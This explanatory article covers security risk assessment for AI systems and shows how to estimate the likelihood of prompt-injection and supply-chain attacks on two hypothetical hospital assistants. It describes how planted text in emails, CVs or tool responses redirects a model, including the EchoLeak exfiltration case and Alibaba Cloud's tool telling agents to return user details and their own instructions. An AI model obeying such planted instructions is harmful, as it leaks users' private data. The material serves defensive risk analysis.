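# Estimating the likelihood of attacks on AI systems from opportunity, capability and exposure

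## What a likelihood estimate for an AI attack says

Estimating the likelihood of attacks is a step in security risk assessment, which organisations use to decide which dangers to a computer system deserve money and attention. Likelihood is the probability that a stated harmful event happens to a stated system within a stated period. Impact is how bad the event would be, and risk combines the two. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), multiplies likelihood by impact and calls the product exposure. In one of its examples, analysts assess a health information system with about 12,000 records. They estimate a 70% chance that a known hacking group will target the system and a 30% chance that the attack then works, so the likelihood of a successful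 attack is 21%. Disclosure of the records would cost about $2.5 million, so the exposure is $525,000.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems, many of which now run on large language models. These models have a weakness called prompt injection. Writing only "prompt injection is likely" in the risk register is easy but close to useless, because of the nature of that weakness.

### Prompt injection

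A language model takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. In an application built on one, the software puts the operator's standing instructions before every conversation, and often retrieves documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the text. The model may also have tools, which are functions such as a database search or an email sender that the software runs when the model's output calls for them. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, uses "agent" for software that runs tools in a loop, feeding each result back into the next prompt.

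The model receives the operator's instructions and any outside text as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing the query so that the database engine never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no such division between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions or by marking outside text as outside text, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever stop the attacks completely.

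In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make the model act against its operator's wishes. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and need not come from the user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, without ever logging in to anything. NIST points out that the user is often the victim. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's national cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), describes a 2025 case called EchoLeak, in which an outsider could email instructions to someone whose organisation used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it to answer one of the user's questions. Copilot would then collect private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's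 server, without the user clicking on anything.

### Two hospital assistants

A hypothetical hospital has two AI assistants. The booking assistant is a public system, which accepts input from anyone on the internet. It is on the hospital's website, requires no login, and looks up and changes bookings by reference number. The records assistant is an internal system, which accepts input only from logged-in members of an organisation. Staff use it to ask about patients. It reads patient records and referral emails from outside the hospital, and it can send email.

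An outsider can type anything to the booking assistant. They cannot type to the records assistant, but they can write something that looks like a referral and wait for a doctor to ask the assistant about it.

### An estimate that someone can check

Suppose the hospital's security officer writes "prompt injection is likely" next to the records assistant. A year later, the logs show a handful of emails with hidden instructions. The assistant followed one of them and looked up a record, but no data left the hospital. One colleague says the officer was right because people tried, while another disagrees because no patient came to harm. They can't settle it because the officer didn't specify which event was likely.

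"Likely" is vague too, but this has a known remedy. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines "likely" as roughly 55% to 75%, and discourages constructions such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without making one. Applying the scale to the officer's sentence gives a probability of 55% to 75%, but the event is still undefined. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that measuring a forecast's accuracy requires both a number and an event defined clearly enough to tell whether it happened.

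An estimate might give a probability for the statement "an outsider obtains patient data through this assistant within 12 months". At the end of the 12 months, this either has happened or hasn't. The statement is definite because it specifies the attacker, route, system, harm and period, and changing any of these can change the probability. Changing "an outsider" to "anyone" means the estimate must also cover a nurse who misuses an existing login. Shortening the period to one month leaves less time for the event to happen.

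The route deserves more care than it usually gets. "Through this assistant" is broad, and for the booking assistant that is a good thing. Someone who guesses a reference number and politely asks for the booking may get a stranger's appointment details with no injection at all. An estimate of the harm should count that case, and an estimate of "prompt injection" would miss it. For the records assistant the hospital may want something narrower, for example:

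> There is a probability *p* that, during 2027, a person with no hospital login will obtain identifiable information about at least one patient through an email that the records assistant reads.

Even this leaves some cases open to dispute, such as whether a security tester hired by the hospital counts. It may also be unclear whether the booking assistant discloses patient data if it reveals only that someone has an appointment at the cancer clinic, though that probably should count. It is best to settle these questions before the year starts.

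Quinn and colleagues use nearly this form but leave out the time period. They build each risk scenario from an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. In their sample sentence, an outside criminal exploits a software flaw in a customer data site and takes confidential data. The 21% in the health-records example also lacks a time period, because the group's 70% chance of targeting the system has no deadline. Without one, nobody can compare the 21% with a yearly security budget or say when the forecast has failed.

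Checking an estimate also requires that someone would notice an attack. Quinn and colleagues remark that copying data out of a system disrupts nothing, so the victim may not detect it. A year without a known breach is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. A hospital that keeps no such logs may never learn whether its records assistant was attacked, however precise its estimate was.

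A single outcome proves little about a probability. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* gives the example of a forecast that a law had a 25% chance of being upheld, which neither result could show to be wrong. Only a set of forecasts can reveal such errors. If the hospital gives each of twenty separate events a 5% chance, about one should happen. Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes, and say this is common in finance but rare in cybersecurity. A single hospital will collect this evidence slowly, which is a reason to get the components of each estimate right instead of waiting for outcomes to correct the overall figure.

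### Three parts of likelihood

The components are these:

> expected harmful events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success reaches the stated harm

An attempt is one deliberate try at an attack, whether or not it works. For the records assistant, an attempt can be counted as successful when the assistant follows the planted instruction, such as by looking up a patient's record. The success leads to the stated harm when the outsider obtains the record. Where the boundary between success and harm falls matters less than keeping it in the same place, because moving it can cause the same obstacle to be counted twice or not at all. The product is an expected count, which can be larger than one, and converting it to a probability takes a further step.

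Conventional schemes often divide likelihood into only two parts. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* describes the scheme in NIST's older guide to risk assessment, using the example of attackers who flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. The scheme combines the likelihood of attacks with the probability that an attack causes downtime. Two parts are enough in that case because a successful flood means downtime.

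A language model can follow an attacker's instructions without the attack causing the harm a company is worried about. The *AI Security Overview*, part of the AI Exchange guide that the software security foundation OWASP maintains, gives an example. An agent built on a language model is in theory open to indirect prompt injection. But if the company's only worry is leaked data, and the system has no way of sending data to an attacker, the threat "remains theoretical". The model might follow every planted instruction and the leak would still not happen, because the third part of the estimate, the chance that a manipulated model leads to harm, is zero. Someone using only two parts has to include this chance in "success". Otherwise, they will mistake a test in which the model followed 30% of planted instructions for evidence of a 30% chance of a breach per attempt.

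Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar breakdown for a different problem, criminals who use AI to attack other people's systems. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through all the steps of an attack, and the damage. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor in one scenario. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than about probabilities. Some of that difference is expected, because probabilities are capped at one and counts have no upper limit. Still, it suggests that attempts per year will usually be the least certain of the three numbers.

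Most of what an assessor knows about a system mainly affects one part of the estimate. Attempts per year depend on opportunity, meaning the route, position and time an attacker has for getting input to the system or access to its servers. They also depend on motive, which is what an attacker stands to gain, weighed against cost and the risk of being caught. The chance of success depends on the attacker's capability (skill, knowledge, tools and money) and on resistance, which is how hard it is for an attacker of a given capability to succeed. Whether a successful attack leads to the harm depends largely on access scope, meaning the data the system can read and the tools it can use. The records assistant reads whole patient records and can send email, so an outsider who gets it to follow instructions has most of what they need to cause the harm.

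Some factors affect more than one of the three numbers. Access scope also affects motive, because a system with access to more is a more attractive target. Opportunity also affects success, because an outsider with hours to spend on the booking assistant can keep rewording a request until one version works. The three numbers therefore have to describe the same attackers. Multiplying amateurs' attempts by professionals' success rate gives a figure that describes neither group.

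### The OWASP list

OWASP has its own list of aspects for rating probability and credits each to one or more of three sources: its own work, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method for quantifying security risk) and ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for security risk management. The last column of the table shows whether each aspect falls under opportunity, capability or exposure.

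| Aspect | Frameworks credited | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, in the sense of attacker access | OWASP, FAIR | Attempts per year |
| Risk of getting caught | FAIR | Attempts per year |
| Capabilities, tools and budget | ISO/IEC 27005, OWASP, FAIR | Chance of success |
| Susceptibility of the system | ISO/IEC 27005, FAIR | Chance of success |
| Motive | OWASP, FAIR, ISO/IEC 27005 | Attempts per year |
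| Number of potential attackers | OWASP | Attempts per year |
| Data on incidents and attempts | ISO/IEC 27005 | Evidence for any part |

Susceptibility is the inverse of resistance. The last row differs from the others because past incidents help an assessor estimate how likely an attack is but don't make it more likely. OWASP calls the entries examples and gives them no weights, so an assessor can use the list to check that nothing is missing. Rating scales that turn such aspects into scores are separate from this list.

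Nothing in the list corresponds to access scope. OWASP treats a model's ability to trigger actions mainly as something that raises impact. This is reasonable for a loosely stated threat, because the same injection does more damage in a system with more tools. But when the estimate specifies the harm in advance, the tools affect whether that harm can happen at all, so they belong under likelihood. OWASP's own example of the agent that cannot send data out works this way.

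Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that multiplying likelihood by impact fails for systems at massive scale, where a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. Multiplying a severe harm by a tiny likelihood then produces a falsely reassuring score. Microsoft would instead set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

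This is a strong objection to likelihoods per interaction, but a much weaker one to a likelihood for a stated system over a stated period, which already includes the volume of use. A behaviour that occurs thousands of times a day is almost certain to appear within hours. In a system with two hundred conversations a day, the same behaviour would appear by chance about once in fourteen years. But an attacker who finds the one wording in a million that works will use it every time, so a failure rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to the chance that an attempt succeeds.

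## Opportunity and motive: who can reach the system and who would try

The number of attempts per year depends on how many people can both reach the system and want something from it badly enough to try. Every visitor to the hospital's website can type to the booking assistant, but hardly any of them wants a stranger's appointment details, while a blackmailer who badly wants patient records may have no way in. It therefore makes sense to list who can reach the system and then ask what each of them would gain from an attack.

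### Five routes

The table gives rough judgements for the two hospital assistants. A gateway is a server that passes requests on to the model.

| Route | Who holds it | Cost to the attacker | How long it stays open | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing to the system | Anyone online (booking), staff (records) | Minutes | As long as the service runs | Moderate, if someone reads the logs |
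| Planting content it reads | Anyone who can email the hospital (records) | One email | Until someone removes every copy of the text | Low |
| Reaching servers or gateways | Anyone who finds an open server or a leaked key | Little for a leaked key, a lot for a well-defended server | Until the hospital closes the gap or replaces the key | Moderate, since the hospital owns the logs |
| Compromising a supplier | The supplier's staff and subcontractors, and anyone who breaks in | Nothing for a company that already handles the data, a lot for an outsider | Weeks or months | Low, since the hospital has no logs there |
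| Acting as an insider | Staff with a login | Minutes, plus the risk to a career | As long as the job lasts | Low at the time, high once someone investigates |

An attacker who types to an assistant gets an answer straight away. Someone who fails with the booking assistant sees how it refused and can try again a minute later. The hospital may have their messages on file but cannot link them to a name. A member of staff gets equally quick answers from the records assistant but has to use their own login, so they have far more to lose if they are caught.

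OWASP points out that an attacker who plants content only has to get a document into the collection the system searches, and never has to query the system. That collection may draw on shared drives, support tickets or web pages, so many more people can often write to it than can log in. The records assistant searches email, so anyone with an email account can plant content. But the attacker doesn't get a quick answer, because they can't see whether the assistant has retrieved their email and may wait weeks for a doctor to ask a question that brings it up.

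Attackers lose little by waiting, because the text they plant can remain in the system. Systems that retrieve documents to answer questions often copy them into a separate search index, and OWASP warns that deleting the original does not automatically delete the copy. A hospital could remove a suspicious referral from its mailbox while the text continued to influence answers. This is hard to detect because users see their question and the answer, but not the retrieved passages. Unless each answer includes a record of its sources, nobody can later tell whether a planted document had any effect.

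Someone who reaches the hospital's servers can read the logs without having to trick the model. They can also write directly into the index if its database accepts outside connections, which OWASP mentions as the default in some products. Leaked keys are an easier way in. A key is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and anyone with a copy can use it until the owner replaces it. Thieves have automated the search for keys. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) reports that one operator took bait keys from decoy servers and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds.

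Insiders already have a login, and the assistant may give them access to more than that login is supposed to allow. According to OWASP, the assistant's index rarely enforces the permissions that protected each document in its source system. A nurse who can't open a neighbour's file in the records system might therefore get a summary of it by asking the assistant. The log will record the nurse's name, but the request will be hard to spot because it is worded like the thousands of ordinary questions about patients around it.

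### The supplier route and the Dragos study

A hospital that doesn't run a model on its own machines sends each prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers. It may send prompts through a router, a service that forwards requests to a pool of providers. A hosted model can only process readable text, so, as OWASP stresses, the customer's data leaves in readable form. For the records assistant, this includes any part of a patient record in a prompt.

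*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test that the industrial security company Dragos published in November 2026. Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are planted secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. It found break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts and disregard for customers' privacy settings.

From July to November, the team sent prompts to widely used AI services, and each prompt contained links and login credentials that appeared nowhere else. Some of the credentials were working keys to empty Amazon Web Services cloud accounts that logged all activity. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who tried it must have read that prompt or got the key from someone who had. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could trace each use to the exact prompt,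 model, router and privacy setting.

The team also mapped the routes that prompts took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos traced roughly 2,000 routes this way, and on several hundred of them at least one system remained unidentified. These gaps make it hard to list who has the opportunity to attack, because a customer can't assess a company it doesn't know about.

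Dragos's worst finding was that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers stole every request. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived.

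If so, no privacy setting would have protected those requests. Many providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which they are not supposed to store a prompt after answering it. But an attacker who copies the prompt on arrival doesn't need the provider to store it. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had this setting turned on.

The thieves tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, and tried to add their own users to keep access. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

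Other people read the prompts without breaking into any system. On one marketplace that sends each request to the lowest-priced seller, some sellers offered models at low prices, turned on logging and read the prompts they received. One person on a home connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a server. Dragos also found a router forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them.

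A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts that reached its models between July and October. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. It also fetched links from prompts sent through American companies that resell its models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

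Opening such links can have an innocent explanation. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of these events, summarises a statement by the AI company MiniMax responding to a notice from the router OpenRouter. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. It also said it had found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked, and had switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed. Automatic scanning would explain why a machine fetched a link, but not why someone shared one in an office chat.

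OpenRouter removed three providers in response, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer models), some only as a precaution, and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company says whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found.

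Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises two providers' own reports, which give an idea of how long this route can stay open. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests from 21 October to 8 November, about 18 days. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token while working on a public project. Outsiders used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. Together AI's *Security event* (2026), addressed to customers, dates the prompts to June and July, but the company did not notify the public until November.

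These thieves wanted cloud accounts and had no particular interest in hospitals. But the three breached providers were handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too. A patient's record could therefore end up with a criminal who never looked for it. On this route, the relevant motive is to attack the provider, so being an uninteresting target gives a small hospital little protection. The hospital also needs a separate estimate for this route, because an estimate that covers only "an email that the records assistant reads" doesn't include it.

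The study's overall rate of about two hundred stolen keys out of two million prompts, or one in ten thousand, is nearly meaningless for a single customer. Customers lose prompts only when their provider is breached, and then they lose them together. In the largest case, the provider lost every test prompt in those windows. The useful number would be the chance per year that someone breaks into a provider like the hospital's. Estimating it from the study would require dividing the three breaches by the number of providers tested, then judging how closely the hospital's provider resembles them.

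Three is also a minimum, because a canary token raises an alarm only when someone uses it. A thief who searched the prompts for medical records and ignored the cloud keys would have gone unnoticed.

The hospital may still be safer using a specialist supplier's model than running its own. OWASP asks for a fair comparison of the two options, because the supplier may protect its servers better than the customer could.

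### What an attacker would gain

An opportunity matters only if someone wants to use it. OWASP suggests asking what an attacker could gain by misleading a particular model. A spammer can add certain words to an email to get it past a filter, and benefits directly if this works. A patient who sends a photograph of a rash to a diagnostic model could in theory fool it too, perhaps by painting their skin, but would usually only deprive themselves of a correct diagnosis.

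OWASP then gives an exception to its own example. If the patient could claim compensation because a restaurant's food supposedly caused the rash, they would have a motive to seek a false diagnosis, even though the model and the route are the same. An assessor therefore has to rate motive separately for each harm by asking who would want it.

A criminal gang would gain almost nothing from getting the details of one person's appointment out of the booking assistant, but that person's violent ex-partner might spend days trying to find out when and where it is. There may be only one such attacker in the city, but they might make more attempts than everyone else combined, and an assessor who thinks only about the typical visitor will miss them.

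The records assistant gives a different group a reason to try. A patient waiting for an operation might get hidden text into a referral, telling the assistant to describe the case as urgent. Such patients have no interest in stealing data, so an estimate of data theft wouldn't include them. If the hospital also worries about queue-jumping, it needs a separate estimate that covers a much larger group of people with a motive.

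The risk of getting caught affects these people differently. A nurse who looks up a neighbour is named in the log and could lose their career. The patient can blame whoever drafted the letter. An anonymous visitor from another country has very little to fear from the hospital. A route that many people can use anonymously may therefore produce more attempts than one that gives a few named people much better access.

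### Alibaba Cloud and lists of typical attackers

Assessors often work out motives from a list of typical attackers. OWASP's questions mention people seeking fame, disgruntled employees and competitors. Such a list would probably have missed a case that came to light in December 2026.

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company, has a command-line tool that customers, or AI agents working for them, use to manage rented servers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had used the tool normally for about an hour when it began returning errors. Some of the responses contained a 7,153-byte block of English text with instructions for the AI agent running the tool. The instructions were to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions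 and tools, none of which the developer's queries required.

This was indirect prompt injection, but the instructions came from a supplier, through its official product, to a customer. The developer found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which is evidence that nobody had tampered with the responses in transit.

Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a control against suspected abuse. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and it promised to stop returning such requests as prompts. Frequent calls do not fully explain the behaviour, because the developer could also trigger the text with a single request, although the earlier hour of heavy use may still have had an effect. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent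 the data.

Most assessors would have counted Alibaba Cloud among the defenders. MiniMax's explanation for visiting links in customers' prompts describes a similar case, in which a company used its existing access to the text for its own security. A company in this position can act with almost no extra effort and may not consider its actions an attack.

Adam Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014) recommends starting from the software instead of from a list of attackers. The Alibaba case is a good argument for this. An assessor who asks whose text can reach the model will identify the cloud provider's error messages without having to suspect the provider. A list of attackers is still useful afterwards as a reminder of motives the assessor may have overlooked.

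Whether an abuse check counts as an attack depends on how the hospital words its estimate. An estimate of "criminal theft of patient data" would exclude it. Patients would probably prefer the wording "an outside party obtains patient data through text that the assistant reads", which would include a supplier that collected the data for security reasons.

### How often people who could attack do

Records of past incidents are the obvious source for estimating how often attacks occur. OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a sister project of the AI Exchange, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that the project's page for the 2026 edition cites new research on thousands of real AI security incidents. Prompt injection kept first place in that edition, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest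 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

Injection ranks first despite few incidents, so the ranking must reflect more than the number of incidents, such as how much damage experts think injection could do. That is reasonable for a list meant to raise awareness, which is how the AI Exchange describes top tens. But the hospital can't conclude from the ranking that injection is the most frequent attack, let alone estimate its probability.

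Even a complete list of incidents would not give the incident rate, because it would leave out how many systems were in use. Suppose a database contains 40 breaches of hospital chatbots in one year. That is one breach for every ten hospitals with such a chatbot if 400 hospitals had one, but one for every thousand if 40,000 did. An increase from one year to the next may only mean that more hospitals bought chatbots.

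Reporting is also uneven. When OpenRouter published its notice, it linked to statements from three providers and added that not all affected providers had posted publicly. The three breached providers in the Dragos study couldn't have reported the break-ins earlier because they didn't know about them. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump in November 2026, when Dragos published the results of several months of sending bait, although the first of these break-ins happened in July.

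Failed attempts usually don't get recorded as incidents. The Alibaba Cloud prompts became public because one developer read the raw response and posted it on a forum. Nobody outside the company knows how many other agents received the same text and ignored it, or how many followed it.

An assessor who has only an incident count can't tell whether it reflects many attempts that mostly fail or a few that often succeed. Ten successful injections a year could come from 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.1%, or from 20 attempts with a success rate of 50%. If someone then discovers a trick that works half the time, the same 10,000 attempts would produce 5,000 successes a year, while the 20 attempts would still produce ten.

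Evidence collected on purpose avoids some of these problems. Dragos knew how many prompts it had sent, so it could report that one provider lost all of them during certain periods and that one lab opened links from more than half. The hospital can do something similar on a small scale by counting the incoming emails that contain hidden instructions, including those the assistant ignored. Dragos also recommends that developers plant canary tokens in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. For the records assistant, the token could be a working key to an empty account, placed in the file of an invented patient.

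A count from one hospital will be small and often zero. But it has a known denominator and includes failed attacks, so it should probably get more weight in the hospital's estimate than a much larger number from a public database.

### Whether anyone can predict a deliberate attack

A deeper objection, which better records wouldn't fix, is that attempts have no stable frequency to estimate. Attackers look for the weakest defense and change their plans when someone repairs it. Floods don't adapt in this way, which is why past floods are a guide to future ones.

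In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized a formula that American agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorism. He argued, among other things, that the formula ignores correlations among its factors and that the numbers people put into it are subjective and ambiguous. Multiplying attempts by the chance of success and the chance of harm has the same structure, so the same objections apply.

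The correlation between attempts and success rates can matter a lot. For example, two hospitals have the same kind of assistant, but planted instructions work 40% of the time at one and 2% at the other. Attackers identify the weaker hospital and direct all ten of the year's attempts at it. On average, each hospital receives five attempts, and the average success rate is 21%. Multiplying these averages gives about one success per hospital, but the actual average is two, because the weaker hospital suffers four and the stronger one none.

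Assessors can avoid this mistake by estimating each system separately, using that system's own number of attempts and success rate. It is harder to account for how attackers adapt over time. If the weak hospital fixes its assistant, some attackers will give up and others may go after its model provider instead. An assessor who assumes ten attempts a year both before and after the fix will get the remaining email risk wrong and may overlook the new risk at the model provider.

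Defenders and suppliers change their behaviour too. Alibaba Cloud announced within days of the developer's report that it would stop sending the prompts, so a frequency measured at the start of that week could have been out of date by the end.

Economics is part of the answer. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley ask why most users seem to get through each year unharmed when the internet is full of weaknesses that attackers could exploit. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across everyone they attack. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack that looks easy against one victim can therefore bankrupt an attacker who tries it on everyone.

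The condition for a bulk attack is:

> chance that a target is vulnerable × chance that the attempt works × value of a success > cost per attempt

Suppose a criminal plans to send hospitals referral letters with hidden instructions. One hospital in a hundred has an AI assistant that reads such letters and can send data out, the instructions work one time in ten, and a set of stolen records sells for $500. Each letter brings in 50 cents on average. If a convincing letter costs $5 to write, the criminal loses money, so the attack shouldn't happen on a large scale even though some hospitals are vulnerable. If software can write the letter for 10 cents, the attack makes a profit of 40 cents per letter.

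Reasoning from attackers' expected profit gives an assessor a reason to expect few attacks of a certain kind, which an incident database can't provide for an attack that is still new. It also allows for adaptation, because it predicts that attackers will move to where the expected profit is higher. But it only covers people who attack in bulk for money. The violent ex-partner isn't trying to make a profit and already knows which patient to ask about. Alibaba Cloud wasn't selling what it asked for either, and it already had a channel to every agent that used its tool.

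Cox's objection applies most strongly to an assessor who treats last year's rate as a fixed property of the system, and less to one who states a probability for the coming year as a judgement, given the present defences and attackers. People can be badly wrong in such judgements, but they can improve by checking their estimates against what happens. The hospital should therefore write down the defences it is assuming and make a new estimate as soon as they change. It should also make separate estimates for bulk attackers and for people with a personal reason, because the economic argument can justify a low estimate only for bulk attackers. The hospital has to check that low estimate against current costs, since the cost of writing a convincing referral letter has probably fallen considerably since 2011.

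## Capability: the skill an attack needs and how often it succeeds

An outsider who emails the hospital a referral with hidden instructions has made an attempt. Whether it succeeds depends on the outsider's capability and on the skill the attack requires. Required skill is the least capability with which a given attack can succeed, so it stays the same whoever tries it. People often confuse capability with required skill, and a box labelled "skill" on a risk form could mean either. They have opposite effects, since success becomes more likely as the attacker's capability rises and less likely as the required skill rises.

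### The dispute over OWASP's skill factor

This ambiguity started an edit war on OWASP's website. Besides its AI guide, OWASP publishes a Risk Rating Methodology for ordinary web applications. Assessors rate the likely attackers' skill from 1 (no technical skills) to 9 (security penetration skills) and average that rating with seven other factors. A higher average means a higher likelihood, so rating the attackers as experts raises it.

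Some readers thought the factor meant the skill an attack requires, and they kept reversing the numbers. In August 2018, a contributor called Jameswartell complained on OWASP's discussion page that the last five edits were people undoing each other's changes. Jameswartell insisted that the factor describes the people who are expected to attack. A critic, kxp43, replied with a hypothetical flaw that reveals every credit card number in a system to anyone who clicks once in a browser. Exploiting it takes almost no skill, yet the assessor would have to enter 1 for skill, which lowers the score. The assessor would enter 9 in kxp43's opposite example, where the attacker has to write custom code to learn someone's favourite type of animal from an encrypted file that is online for one minute a year.

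Jameswartell answered that OWASP already has a separate factor for ease of exploit, on which the one-click flaw scores 9. It also made sense to rate the attackers separately, because Jameswartell's company expected foreign governments to attack some of its systems but ignore its entertainment software. If both had the same bug, only a factor about the attackers could show that the likely targets were in more danger.

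OWASP kept Jameswartell's version. The page now opens with a disclaimer that mentions years of debate about attackers' skill, recommends several other methods, and rules out further edits on the subject. Agentic Threat Modeling, a scoring guide for AI agents, scores skill the way kxp43 wanted. It rates attacks "unlikely" if they need a sophisticated attacker and several simultaneous failures of the defences, and rates them higher if they need only moderate skill. An assessor who copies "skill: high" from one scheme to the other will reverse its meaning.

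### The share of attackers who are good enough

Both sides had a point, but an average can't represent how the effect of the attackers' skill depends on the skill the attack requires. It is better to estimate the share of likely attackers who have the required skill.

Suppose experts make up 1% of the people who attack an online game and 40% of those who attack a defence contractor. Both targets use software with the one-click flaw and another flaw that only an expert can exploit. The table shows the share of each target's attackers who could exploit each flaw.

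| Flaw | Online game | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| One-click | 100% | 100% |
| Expert-only | 1% | 40% |

The contractor's more skilled attackers make the expert-only flaw forty times as dangerous per attempt but make no difference to the one-click flaw. OWASP's average would raise both scores by the same amount. So kxp43 was right to object to how the method treats the one-click flaw, and Jameswartell was right about the same bug in two systems, if the bug is hard to exploit.

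For the hospital, this splits the chance of success in two:

> chance that an attempt succeeds = share of attempts by people with the required skill × how often those people succeed

If one attempt in twenty comes from someone with the required skill, and such people succeed 10% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.5% per attempt. An assessor who takes the 10% from a test by professionals and applies it to every attempt will overestimate that chance twentyfold.

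The share of people able to carry out an attack can change overnight. It may take an expert to find wording that a model will follow, but anyone can paste it once the expert publishes it. A patient who wants an earlier operation probably couldn't invent a working injection, but might well copy one from a forum. An estimate should therefore use the skill needed now, given what is already public.

### Attack potential

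"Skill" also lumps together several obstacles. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products such as smart cards, divides the effort behind an attack into five factors, awards points for each, and calls the total attack potential. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers a method with the same factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
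|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less (0) | More than six months (19) |
| Expertise | Layperson (0) | Experts in several fields (8) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public (0) | Known to very few people (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access (0) | Little or no access (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Several custom-built devices (9) |

The vehicle standard rates an attack's feasibility as high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more.

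The same method can rate an attack on the records assistant, in which an outsider uses a referral email to obtain a patient's record. If the assistant is poorly defended, a proficient person (3 points) might need up to a week (1) and some non-public knowledge of its tools (3). Anyone can send an email, so access is easy (1), and an ordinary computer is enough (0). The total is 8, which counts as high feasibility.

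A well-defended assistant might require an expert (6), up to a month of work (4), the same inside knowledge (3), and special software that generates and tests attacks (4). The expert might also have to send many emails without the hospital noticing, which narrows the window of opportunity (4). The total is 21 points, or low feasibility. The ratings are debatable, but colleagues can debate each one separately, which they couldn't do with a single label like "skill: high".

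European guidance on smart cards assigns separate points to finding an attack and to repeating it. This suits prompt injection particularly well, since finding a working text might score 21 points and copying it hardly any.

Assessors need to avoid counting the window of opportunity twice, because opportunity also determines the number of attempts. They would count it twice if they expected few attempts because the system is hard to reach, and then lowered the chance of success for the same reason.

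Attack potential points describe what it takes to mount an attack that works, but they don't measure how often it works. This is another limit when the target is a language model, because the software around the model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. The same email may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the assessor also needs a measured success rate.

### Knowing how a hospital works

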